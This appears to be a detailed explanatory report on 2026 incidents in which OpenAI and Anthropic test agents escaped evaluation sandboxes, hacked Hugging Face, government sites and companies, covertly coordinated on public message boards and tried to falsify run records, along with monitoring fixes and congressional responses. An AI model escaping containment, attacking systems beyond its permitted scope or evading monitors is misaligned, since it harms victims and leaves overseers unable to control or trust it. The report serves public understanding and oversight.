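| 13 July: The attack on Hugging Face ends | 20 July: OpenAI identifies the agents as its own | 7 |
| 16 July: Hugging Face discloses the attack | 20 July: OpenAI identifies the agents as its own | 4 |

The 56-day figure is approximate because OpenAI dates the staff's observation only to around 26 May. It also slightly understates OpenAI's delay in disclosing the May events, which the company did not mention in its 21 July disclosure. OpenAI first described them publicly on 5 August, about 71 days after they happened.

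The seven-day delay after the attack did less harm to Hugging Face than the earlier delays, because the company had already locked the agents out. It mattered more to OpenAI, whose agents were still running and attacked OpenAI's own network. The two-week delay between the first alert and the break-in did the most harm, because OpenAI could still have stopped the run before anyone else was affected.

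### How the public account changed

When Hugging Face described the break-in on 16 July, it could not identify the source and was still checking whether the agents had reached customer data. It said both flaws in its dataset processing could be used to run code, but OpenAI later said the agents got in through a flaw that only leaked files and found a way to run commands about eleven hours later.

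OpenAI identified its models and the benchmark on 21 July and wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This was true of the alert on 19 July, but readers could easily have thought it meant that OpenAI had caught the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI did not mention the earlier alert, the July outage or that it had restarted the tests four days before the break-in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, still praised OpenAI's cooperation. He said that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety, in a statement included in OpenAI's announcement and quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

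Reuters then reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had not realised its own agent was responsible until after Hugging Face's disclosure. An OpenAI spokeswoman told Reuters that its story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not respond when asked what they were. OpenAI's August report supports the story's central claim that OpenAI found out only after the disclosure. Reuters also wrote that the companies first spoke about the attack around 20 July, which fits OpenAI's account if the customer enquiry on 17 July is not counted as contact between them.

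Hugging Face published its technical timeline on 27 July, with precise times for the actions it had recovered. Forlini reported that most of these actions had failed. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, noted that whenever the attacker sent a destructive command to a cloud service, it used a setting that only simulates the result. The timeline gave outsiders their first detailed view of the attack, but Hugging Face could see little of what had happened inside OpenAI. On 29 July, Hugging Face clarified that the agents had not compromised Modal itself.

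OpenAI published a much shorter update on 28 July. It named Artifactory as the agents' way out and disclosed that they had used four accounts on other services. It now described the "pre-release model" as an internal prototype never meant for release. The wording mattered commercially because OpenAI was then seeking US government approval to release its most powerful model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). OpenAI also said that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in the attack. It still did not say when it had learned that its agents were responsible.

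It answered that question on 5 August, in a talk at the Black Hat security conference. The talk also revealed that the message board dated from May and that OpenAI had found Artifactory compromised days before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI began testing the research model on 7 May, and that within a day the model had found a way to write to the server and left a note for other agents. The August report gives a slower sequence, with an accidental file on 8 May and the first note on 12 May. It also dates the earliest file from any agent to 20 April, before OpenAI began testing the research model.

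In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI added that there had been an alert on 27 June and advice to let the run continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on this. OpenAI also corrected its July explanation of how the agents reached the internet. It had written that they moved through its research network until they found a machine with access, but now said that they had sent their requests through Artifactory.

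Wijk and colleagues published their investigation on the same day without having seen OpenAI's report. The two accounts differ on the agents' main motive and seem to conflict over whether the agents succeeded in falsifying their records. OpenAI wrote that no attempt it had observed affected the logs its scorers or monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues found false command results in at least 96 (about 7%) of the records OpenAI had given them. In one, an agent ran a command that should have returned "REAL" but received "SPOOFTEST". Perhaps OpenAI meant that the agents never changed a log after it had been written, or that its scorers use different logs. Either way, its statement is too broad. All the false entries that Wijk and colleagues found were small and obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

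### How long the attack lasted

Published figures for the length of the attack range from two and a half days to a week or more, mainly because they measure different things. Hugging Face wrote in its technical timeline that the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside its infrastructure. This matches the interval of just under 58 hours between the first leak of production credentials, at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, and the last recovered action, at 14:14 UTC on 13 July.

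The recovered actions begin at 02:28 UTC on 9 July, for a total of about four and a half days. Hugging Face reconstructed them from logs on an outside machine that the agents had used, so they include work done before the break-in. The SANS course's figure of about four days is close to this longer total.

Two and a half days is the best figure for the length of the break-in itself. The wider campaign lasted about five and a half days if it began when agents regained internet access on 8 July, or eleven days if it also includes the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

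### The terms of the outside investigation

OpenAI and the investigators agreed the terms on 29 July. Two staff members from METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. After they found gaps in their data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. At first they had the records of about 285 agents, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They later received the records of 1,196 agents, chosen by a broader search for agents that had used the message board, and revised their findings substantially.

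The investigators took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000 by their estimate. They could describe the scope and terms of their work freely, but OpenAI had the right to remove any other non-public information. They said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. One passage it removed was about how the research model was trained and used. OpenAI also commented on the draft's structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response.

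The scope was a bigger limitation than the redactions. OpenAI set the period under review as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. The investigators agreed not to examine how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how OpenAI had investigated the attack or what it planned to change. The public therefore has an independent account of how the agents behaved during the attack, but not of why OpenAI missed the warnings. OpenAI said that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, had validated key findings of its own investigation, but it published no separate report from them.

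The investigators also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to search the records, many of which ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads). Sol made mistakes, often accepted an agent's own view of events, and was one of the two models in the attack. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they could not be confident that they would have noticed. They had no access to the research model, so they couldn't test how it would behave in other situations.

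Because of these limits, the percentages are less reliable than the basic account of events. The investigators checked a random sample of messages against the agents' records and estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. This estimate applies only to the board, not to everything OpenAI's agents did that summer.

### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that they had used for messages. It then removed Artifactory from the research environment. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. It found another version from the same family still running and shut it down on 29 July, the day after announcing that it had deactivated the prototype.

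The longer-term security changes address the route the agents took. OpenAI said it would run high-risk code inside virtual machines, with two separate layers of control over network access, so that a single flaw should no longer let an agent out. It also set out to isolate or replace shared services like Artifactory, and to have its own models test the barriers regularly. The old barriers had depended on an outdated understanding of what agents could do.

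OpenAI also extended its monitoring of chains of thought. Other AI systems now check the chains of thought and actions of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when those models use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For the more powerful Astra class, the monitoring covers all tool use. OpenAI estimated that the new system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI already knew about the attack when it improved its monitors, so the estimate is weak evidence of how well they would catch unfamiliar behavior.

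On 27 June, staff received an alert and let the run continue, so more alerts would not have helped. OpenAI's new rule for responding to alerts is more relevant, because it expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. The responders in June had confirmed that the agents were misusing Artifactory, so under this rule they should have stopped the run if someone had classed the alert as severe. OpenAI also promised clearer rules on who must hear about a problem, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It was building tools that could end a run automatically if nobody responded.

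OpenAI is changing its training to make agents less likely to misbehave. It is rewarding models for recognising a broken or impossible task and stopping safely or asking for help. It is also training them to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them. Both changes respond to what happened in July, though it is difficult to train a model to give up at the right moment without making it give up too easily. OpenAI also wants its models to be persistent. Its August report described persistence as both valuable and a cause of the attack.

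These measures slowed OpenAI's work. The company paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-reward stage of training, on its latest models intended for release, moved staff to security and safety, and delayed Astra. On 26 August some research was slowly resuming under the new controls, but OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI's internal safety group and a committee of its foundation's board reviewed the plans. The company was still examining how its staff had handled the early warnings.

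## Other agent breakouts disclosed after July

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI admitted its role in the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic announced that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during hacking tests. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic was the second major AI company that month to disclose such a breach. By mid-October OpenAI had listed 19 incidents on a new disclosures page, Australia's prime minister had announced a breach of a government health portal, and outside researchers had found signs of AI agents probing websites across the US government.

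Most of these events happened before the public knew about the July attack, and the companies found many of them because the attack prompted them to look. Anthropic began its review in response to OpenAI's disclosure, and OpenAI reviewed billions of past runs. The rise in disclosures is therefore poor evidence that agents were misbehaving more often.

A breakout also differs from a hack in which a person directs the agents. Reuters' November story on the AI task force mentions hacks without human authorisation, but The Express Tribune linked that phrase to a report about a hacker who used AI agents and a few thousand dollars to break into scores of sites. The hacker intended those break-ins, and better isolation of test environments would not have prevented them.

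### Anthropic's four cases

Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had attacked real systems, as it explained in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Irregular, the security firm that also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, had built all the tests involved. Claude's instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the internet was available, so Claude did not have to break through anything to reach it.

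In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company whose name matched a real company's web address. It attacked the real company instead, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. All four times, it recognised that the company was real and continued the attack.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5 read fictional instructions for employees to install a software package that did not exist. It wrote a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Registering required an email address. Claude first tried several ways of getting money to pay for a phone number so that it could open an email account, then found a free email provider. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans packages for malware, and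 Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

In the last run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the target as real.

Anthropic identified all three incidents on 24 July and began contacting the victims on 27 July. Neither of the two it reached had noticed anything. House Democrats soon wrote to the company about the cases, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*.

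At first Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which means making a model behave as its developers intend. It withdrew part of that explanation in a longer assessment, which was online by 10 September. There, Anthropic described rerunning the models from points in the original records with the evidence changed. Mythos 5 still attacked when the researchers gave it clearer evidence that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same outputs without the earlier history, were much more likely to recognise a real system.

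Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and admitted relying too much on Claude's stated beliefs. The research model's decision to stop also looks less reassuring, because the model kept attacking in most of the reruns. According to the assessment, Opus 4.7 had also deleted records belonging to its victim, which Anthropic had not mentioned in July.

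This is a reason to be cautious about the motives that the agents in the Hugging Face attack gave in their notes. Wijk and colleagues could not check those motives with similar reruns.

The assessment also disclosed a fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic's July search had missed a set of records that involved internet access. The company then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as severe. That is fairly good evidence that such cases were rare at Anthropic, although Claude itself reviewed the 9.2 million records flagged in the scan's first stage. Anthropic also found that one type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as not real.

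In a simulated version of a hacking test that had no permitted solution, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic was unsure how well these results would apply to real systems.

### The UK institute's test

In July, Mythos 5 acted outside its permitted scope during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which, unlike Anthropic, had deliberately given the model internet access. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) counts 19 actions of this kind, all of them in 10 of the 122 runs that the institute examined. Seven different models took part in those 122 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted.

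The model attacked an outside project without authorisation, but this was only an attempted breakout, since the model had not escaped from anything and the attack caused no known damage.

The institute first reported the incident on 4 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A follow-up published in October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, replayed the scenario. Mythos 5 attacked no less often when told that the target was a real person unconnected to the test, although when asked separately it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement hard to interpret.

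### OpenAI's agents on other people's websites

The agents in the Hugging Face attack had been asked to hack something, but several of OpenAI's other cases began with ordinary research questions, so such a request can't explain them all.

The best-documented breakout is the breach of an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. The agent tried to get non-public data from one health agency, failed, and turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It found a way to make the portal's server carry out its instructions without an account or password. It read parts of the portal's internal files and settings, and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found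 no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, other personal information or credentials.

This happened early on 19 June in Australia, which explains why the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, gave the date as 18 June in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, but OpenAI did not tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for tips from the public. Staff found the email the next day, but Albanese's office heard of it only nine days after OpenAI sent it.

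Albanese announced the breach on 23 September (Smalley and Greig, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, 2026). *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (The Straits Times, 2026) calls it the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for the breach and its handling of the response, and promised money for the country's cyber defences. By then, the Australian government was considering requiring AI companies to report such breaches (The Straits Times, *Australia steps up response to AI*, 2026).

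In the week of 16 October, OpenAI disclosed four more cases from June (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In one, a "highly persistent" internal model got past the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. It repeatedly questioned in its notes whether this was ethical. In another, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet online and made a payment from it, after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned". In a third, an agent looking up public data got into an organisation's internal systems and changed them. OpenAI rated this case and the hospital case "critical".

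Other agents used websites to talk to each other. In May, OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a German wiki, as a message board to share answers and ways around restrictions. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not disclose this for weeks and confirmed it only after Reuters published the story. Researchers then found similar messages on more than ten other sites, including a high school chemistry wiki. TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this activity as closer to spam than to hacking, which seems right, although the agents did bypass restrictions to post.

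### What outside researchers found

Much of the outside evidence comes from the research lab Transluce. Agents had used public services, such as a Portuguese web archive, to send requests to other websites, and the services kept records that anyone could examine. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports, from these records, failed attempts to hack a US Education Department site and Canada's national archive. It also reports that agents used sites of the White House, several federal departments and five states in unintended ways. It found no case in the records of an agent obtaining non-public information.

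On 17 June, agents looking for school statistics made more than 200,000 requests to the US Education Department and tried a basic SQL injection, which hides a database command in an ordinary request. The data appeared to match a question in a Google research benchmark, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026).

It is not certain whose agents made these attempts. Transluce considered the tactics consistent with earlier OpenAI activity but did not confidently attribute the attempts to the company. ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026) reports that on 25 September, the day Transluce announced the Education Department finding, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used Securities and Exchange Commission websites and Census Bureau data. OpenAI said the agents had accessed only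 public information from the two agencies.

Transluce also found signs that agents may have attacked a cryptocurrency exchange as late as September, according to *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026). If those were OpenAI's agents, its new controls had not fully worked. OpenAI has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation.

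### How late the disclosures were

The delays below run from the event to the first public account. Where only the month of an event is known, the delay is a range that allows for any day in that month.

| Developer and system entered or targeted | Event | Made public | Delay in days | Who found it | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: three organisations | April (earliest) | 30 July | 91–120 | Anthropic | Stolen credentials and data, deleted records, malicious code on 15 systems |
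| Anthropic: outside systems, fourth case | January | Early September | About 210–250 | Anthropic | Unauthorised access |
| Anthropic: open-source project in the UK test | July | 4 August | 4–34 | UK AI Security Institute | None, according to the institute |
| OpenAI: DseWiki | May | By 6 September | About 98–128 | OpenAI knew, but Reuters published first | Unauthorised messages |
| OpenAI: Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | 23 September | 96 | OpenAI | Access to internal files; no patient records found to be affected |
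| Uncertain: US Education Department site | 17 June | 25 September | 100 | Transluce | None found |
| OpenAI: hospital data site | June | Mid-October | About 105–135 | OpenAI | Unauthorised download |
| OpenAI: cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | Mid-October | About 110 | OpenAI | Unauthorised payment |

Reuters wrote in November that companies had often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. The claim about delays is accurate, though "weeks" understates most of them. Only the UK case, in which a government institute was running the test, became public within about a month.

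But the totals combine delays in noticing a breach with delays in disclosing it. Anthropic took up to 114 days to notice its earliest cases and then six days to publish them. OpenAI took at most 54 days to record the Medicare breach and then another 42 to make it public. Waiting to publish can be reasonable while a victim fixes a flaw, since early publication would help other attackers, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI took 29 days to email Services Australia.

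The second half of Reuters' statement is true of OpenAI but not of Anthropic, which found all four of its cases itself. OpenAI confirmed the wiki activity only after Reuters exposed it, and outsiders found the other message boards and the probing of Hugging Face in May. The Education Department case is weaker evidence because the agents may not have been OpenAI's.

In September, OpenAI set itself deadlines for disclosing safety incidents, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). It aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. An incident from 6 October, in which an AI grader tried to upload fraudulent reports, was public within ten days. However, complex cases involving third parties go on a slower track with no fixed deadline, and most serious breakouts involve a third party.

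### METR's count and its case for outside investigations

Before the attack on Hugging Face, METR had counted 44 incidents of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions in its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read their chains of thought and review non-public evidence. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR used.

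According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, some of the 44 incidents were escapes from test environments, while in others agents gained extra privileges, made up results or covered their tracks. The figure can't be added to OpenAI's 19 because some incidents may appear in both counts. It also doesn't measure how often agents misbehave, because it depends on what four companies were willing to share. It does show that by May several developers had seen the kinds of behavior that made up the July attack.

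METR wants companies to log such incidents routinely and to investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. Investigators would first establish what the agents did, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. The investigators would then look for the cause in training and assess whether the developer's planned fix would remove it. METR thinks this requires them to interview staff, run the models themselves and search the training data. They might also retrain a model without some of the data to see whether the behaviour disappears.

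One plausible cause is that automatic graders rewarded OpenAI's agents for successful cheating. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, argued in September that this had probably happened. Forlini connects his argument with the hospital case, where OpenAI's grader marked some of the model's responses correct and did not consistently flag how the model had obtained the data. An outsider with access to the training records could find out how common such rewards were.

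METR would do some of the work it recommends, and it concedes that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Still, Anthropic's change of mind is a good reason to look beyond a company's first explanation. Anthropic has since signed an agreement giving METR an initial eight weeks, records from outside the period of the incidents, and access to staff who are allowed to share confidential information. These terms are much closer to METR's proposal than the terms it had at OpenAI.

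### Hacking ability since July

Models have become much better at hacking since the attack. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. In May the best model had passed about 17% of the tasks, though the test set-ups may have differed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded in all of Irregular's simulated network attacks and vulnerability research tasks, compared with 94% and 85% respectively for GPT-5.6 Sol. It was hardly better than Sol at evading detection, and it did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

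Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra was also OpenAI's first model to reach "Critical" in cybersecurity, one level above Sol. The model also went outside its permitted scope in independent tests, according to Gooding, so the behaviour seen in July has not disappeared. OpenAI says that in its own tests, the public version refuses 91.5% of requests that try to trick it into helping with hacking, up from 59% for Sol. These refusals should make it harder for a person to direct an attack, but they offer less protection against a breakout from a test in which the developer has reduced them.

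On 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute reported a larger advance in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both models took over the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed, and did original security research in the process. GPT-5.6 Sol had never taken over this network. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended test network until Claude Mythos Preview did so in April.

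The institute had hardened the new network and had not planted a way in. But it ran the test with the models' safeguards off, and a set-up error gave the models more starting access than intended. The test also had no defenders. A real company would usually have some, though Hugging Face's needed more than two days to lock out the agents in July.

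## How Congress responded

Members of Congress introduced two bills on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. By early December 2026 Congress had passed neither, and its members had sent OpenAI mostly letters, which a company can answer as it likes. Committees can subpoena documents and testimony, but the majority party controls that power. Republicans held the majority in 2026, and most of the demands came from Democrats.

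### The "kill switch" bill

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsored the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would give the power to order a shutdown to the secretary of homeland security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US civilian cyber-defence agency. The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and find that a "covered incident" had occurred. The draft that the sponsors posted lists four kinds:

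- An AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the draft calls a loss-of-control scenario.

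The secretary could then order any proportionate step, from suspending some accounts to shutting the system down. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force while it waited. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. Even without an emergency, companies would have to report covered incidents within 15 days and maintain the ability to shut their systems down. The rules would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop.

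OpenAI's agents pursued goals that OpenAI had not intended, and some of them tried to falsify the records of their runs. But the draft only counts incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were taking a structured test. The government could argue that the exemption ended when the agents left the sandbox, since the draft defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. OpenAI could reply that ExploitGym was "other structured testing", which the draft doesn't define. The draft lets the secretary update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year, but not the definition of an incident. The sponsors used the attack to promote the bill, but the bill might well have given the government no power over that attack.

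The sponsors did not write the AI kill switch bill in response to the attack. The draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026). When Lieu's office later announced the bill in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), it cited the attack as one of two recent incidents that the bill addressed. The other was the Commerce Department's use of an export law to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, which Lieu's office called awkward. On 6 August Lieu said Congress needed to pass the bill that year because models were already hacking other companies (Representative Lieu's office, 2026).

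One practical objection to the kill switch bill is that a capable model might resist being shut down. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* notes that models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable an off switch. OpenAI, however, could stop its test runs but let them continue after the June alert, so a legal duty to have a shutdown mechanism would have changed little.

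The reporting duty might have helped more. Around 26 May, OpenAI staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission, so a 15-day deadline would have fallen around 10 June, a month before the break-in. Whether the duty applied would again depend on the exemption for testing, and on whether someone at OpenAI recognised that what staff had seen was a covered incident.

### Audits and a proposed ban

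The other bill of 23 July, the FRONTIER Act, came from three Republicans and three Democrats, led by Jay Obernolte of California and Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*, a risk counts as catastrophic if it could lead to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or over $1 billion in property damage. The attack on Hugging Face caused no harm on that scale, though the secretary could act on a risk before any harm occurred. The bill would also require independent security audits by auditors accredited by the Commerce Department, according to a news report republished on Representative Lieu's website.

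This bill was also under way before the attack. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Obernolte, 2026) describes it as part of a broader framework, the Great American AI Act. According to *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (DLA Piper, 2026), Obernolte and Trahan released a draft of that framework on 4 June, with provisions on transparency, audits and overriding state AI laws. The final text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is dated 22 July, so the sponsors had a day to adjust it after OpenAI's admission, but the main ideas were at least seven weeks old.

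Trahan has since begun to rewrite it. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026), published on 1 December, she said the new version would place independent evaluators inside the largest AI companies and make developers report near misses as well as critical incidents. The government could order specific corrections or pause a model if its developer failed to reduce a catastrophic risk. Trahan attributed the changes to months of feedback and to fast-changing risks, including AI systems that improve themselves. The near-miss rule fits the events of the summer better than the original threshold does, because OpenAI's agents did little damage in May and June but gave good reason to expect worse.

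Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, went much further on 3 September when they announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would permanently prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligent AI, and would pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules. The agency would monitor leading systems throughout their development, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as making unauthorised cyberattacks, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution.

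The main problem with the proposed ban is its definition of superintelligence. The announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, refers to systems that surpass human intelligence. The official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), also includes systems that match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Read literally, this definition could cover models already on sale.

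Sanders and Casar relied heavily on the July attack. They quoted the agents' messages and said the public had learned in July that more than 1,000 agents had coordinated in secret, although investigators only published that number in late August. But part of the proposal predated the attack. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes the pause as a renewed demand and the ban as new. It calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban, and says OpenAI released its Astra model on the same day.

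### Letters to the companies

Members of Congress began questioning OpenAI before they had much information. In the week after the disclosure, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was due to meet Mark Warner, the most senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Warner's spokesperson would not give the agenda. At a hearing that month, Senator Maria Cantwell used the attack to argue for federal testing of AI models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. On 31 July, the advocacy group Public Citizen called for a congressional investigation in *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026).

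The first bipartisan request came on 3 August, when Andy Ogles, the Tennessee Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, asked OpenAI for a briefing. According to *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026), they wanted to know how the models had got around the safeguards and why OpenAI had not noticed sooner.

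A week later, House Democrats sent two longer letters, one to OpenAI with 29 signatures and one to Anthropic with 22. News reports often add these together and mention 51 House Democrats, but some members may have signed both. The signers asked how OpenAI had monitored its agents, whether the agents had evaded the controls meant to contain them, and what Anthropic had changed since its own breaches. They also called for hearings. Stanciuc wrote that lawmakers repeatedly brought up a Reuters report that monitoring had been off during earlier OpenAI tests.

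OpenAI replied on 31 August. Two days later Casar, who had led the letters, wrote to Altman that the reply was "insufficient" because OpenAI had not released its logs (Representative Casar's office, 2026). He also criticised the limited scope of the investigation into the attack. His office said Anthropic's reply had also fallen short.

Casar had a point, because OpenAI had so much control over the investigators' records and scope. Publishing the full logs would be hard to justify, since they would contain working exploits and possibly other people's credentials. But OpenAI could have offered to show them to congressional staff in private. House Democrats could not force it to.

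Senate Democrats also wrote to the Trump administration in August. In the letter, published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), they cited the attack as an example of why the government could not be "passive" about such capabilities and criticised the administration's improvised restrictions on access to American models.

More letters followed in September, after OpenAI and the outside investigators published their findings. On 9 September Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote to Altman about agents "hijacking public websites" to coordinate. He also cited reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing and that its new Astra model was harder to audit and more prone to deception (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026).

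The next day Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, was more specific. Citing the Hugging Face attack, he asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information that would let them assess the safety and risks of its models, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). This would have made the government less dependent on companies' own accounts. But it was a request, like all the others, and OpenAI's public response was a general statement about the seriousness of the attack and the detailed report it had already published.

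### Hawley's investigation

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was in a stronger position than the Democrats because he chaired the Senate subcommittee responsible for disaster management. He opened an investigation into the attack in a letter to Altman dated 9 September, which contained 16 questions and set a deadline of 1 October. He also asked for internal communications, technical information and documents on OpenAI's policies.

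Hawley called OpenAI "reckless" for not taking stronger action once its researchers knew what the agents were doing (Solender and Curi, 2026, *Scoop*). This is his best-supported charge, since OpenAI's own report describes the decision to let the tests continue in June. He also accused the company of redacting important details and giving outside investigators too little information (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). His questions covered OpenAI's handling of the early warnings, which is the largest gap in the public account.

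Hawley was responding to recent warnings about AI as well as to the attack. OpenAI had admitted its role in the attack seven weeks before his letter and had published its technical report two weeks before it. In the week of the letter, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Hawley used these warnings in his letter and extended his investigation to the "existential risk" of new AI products.

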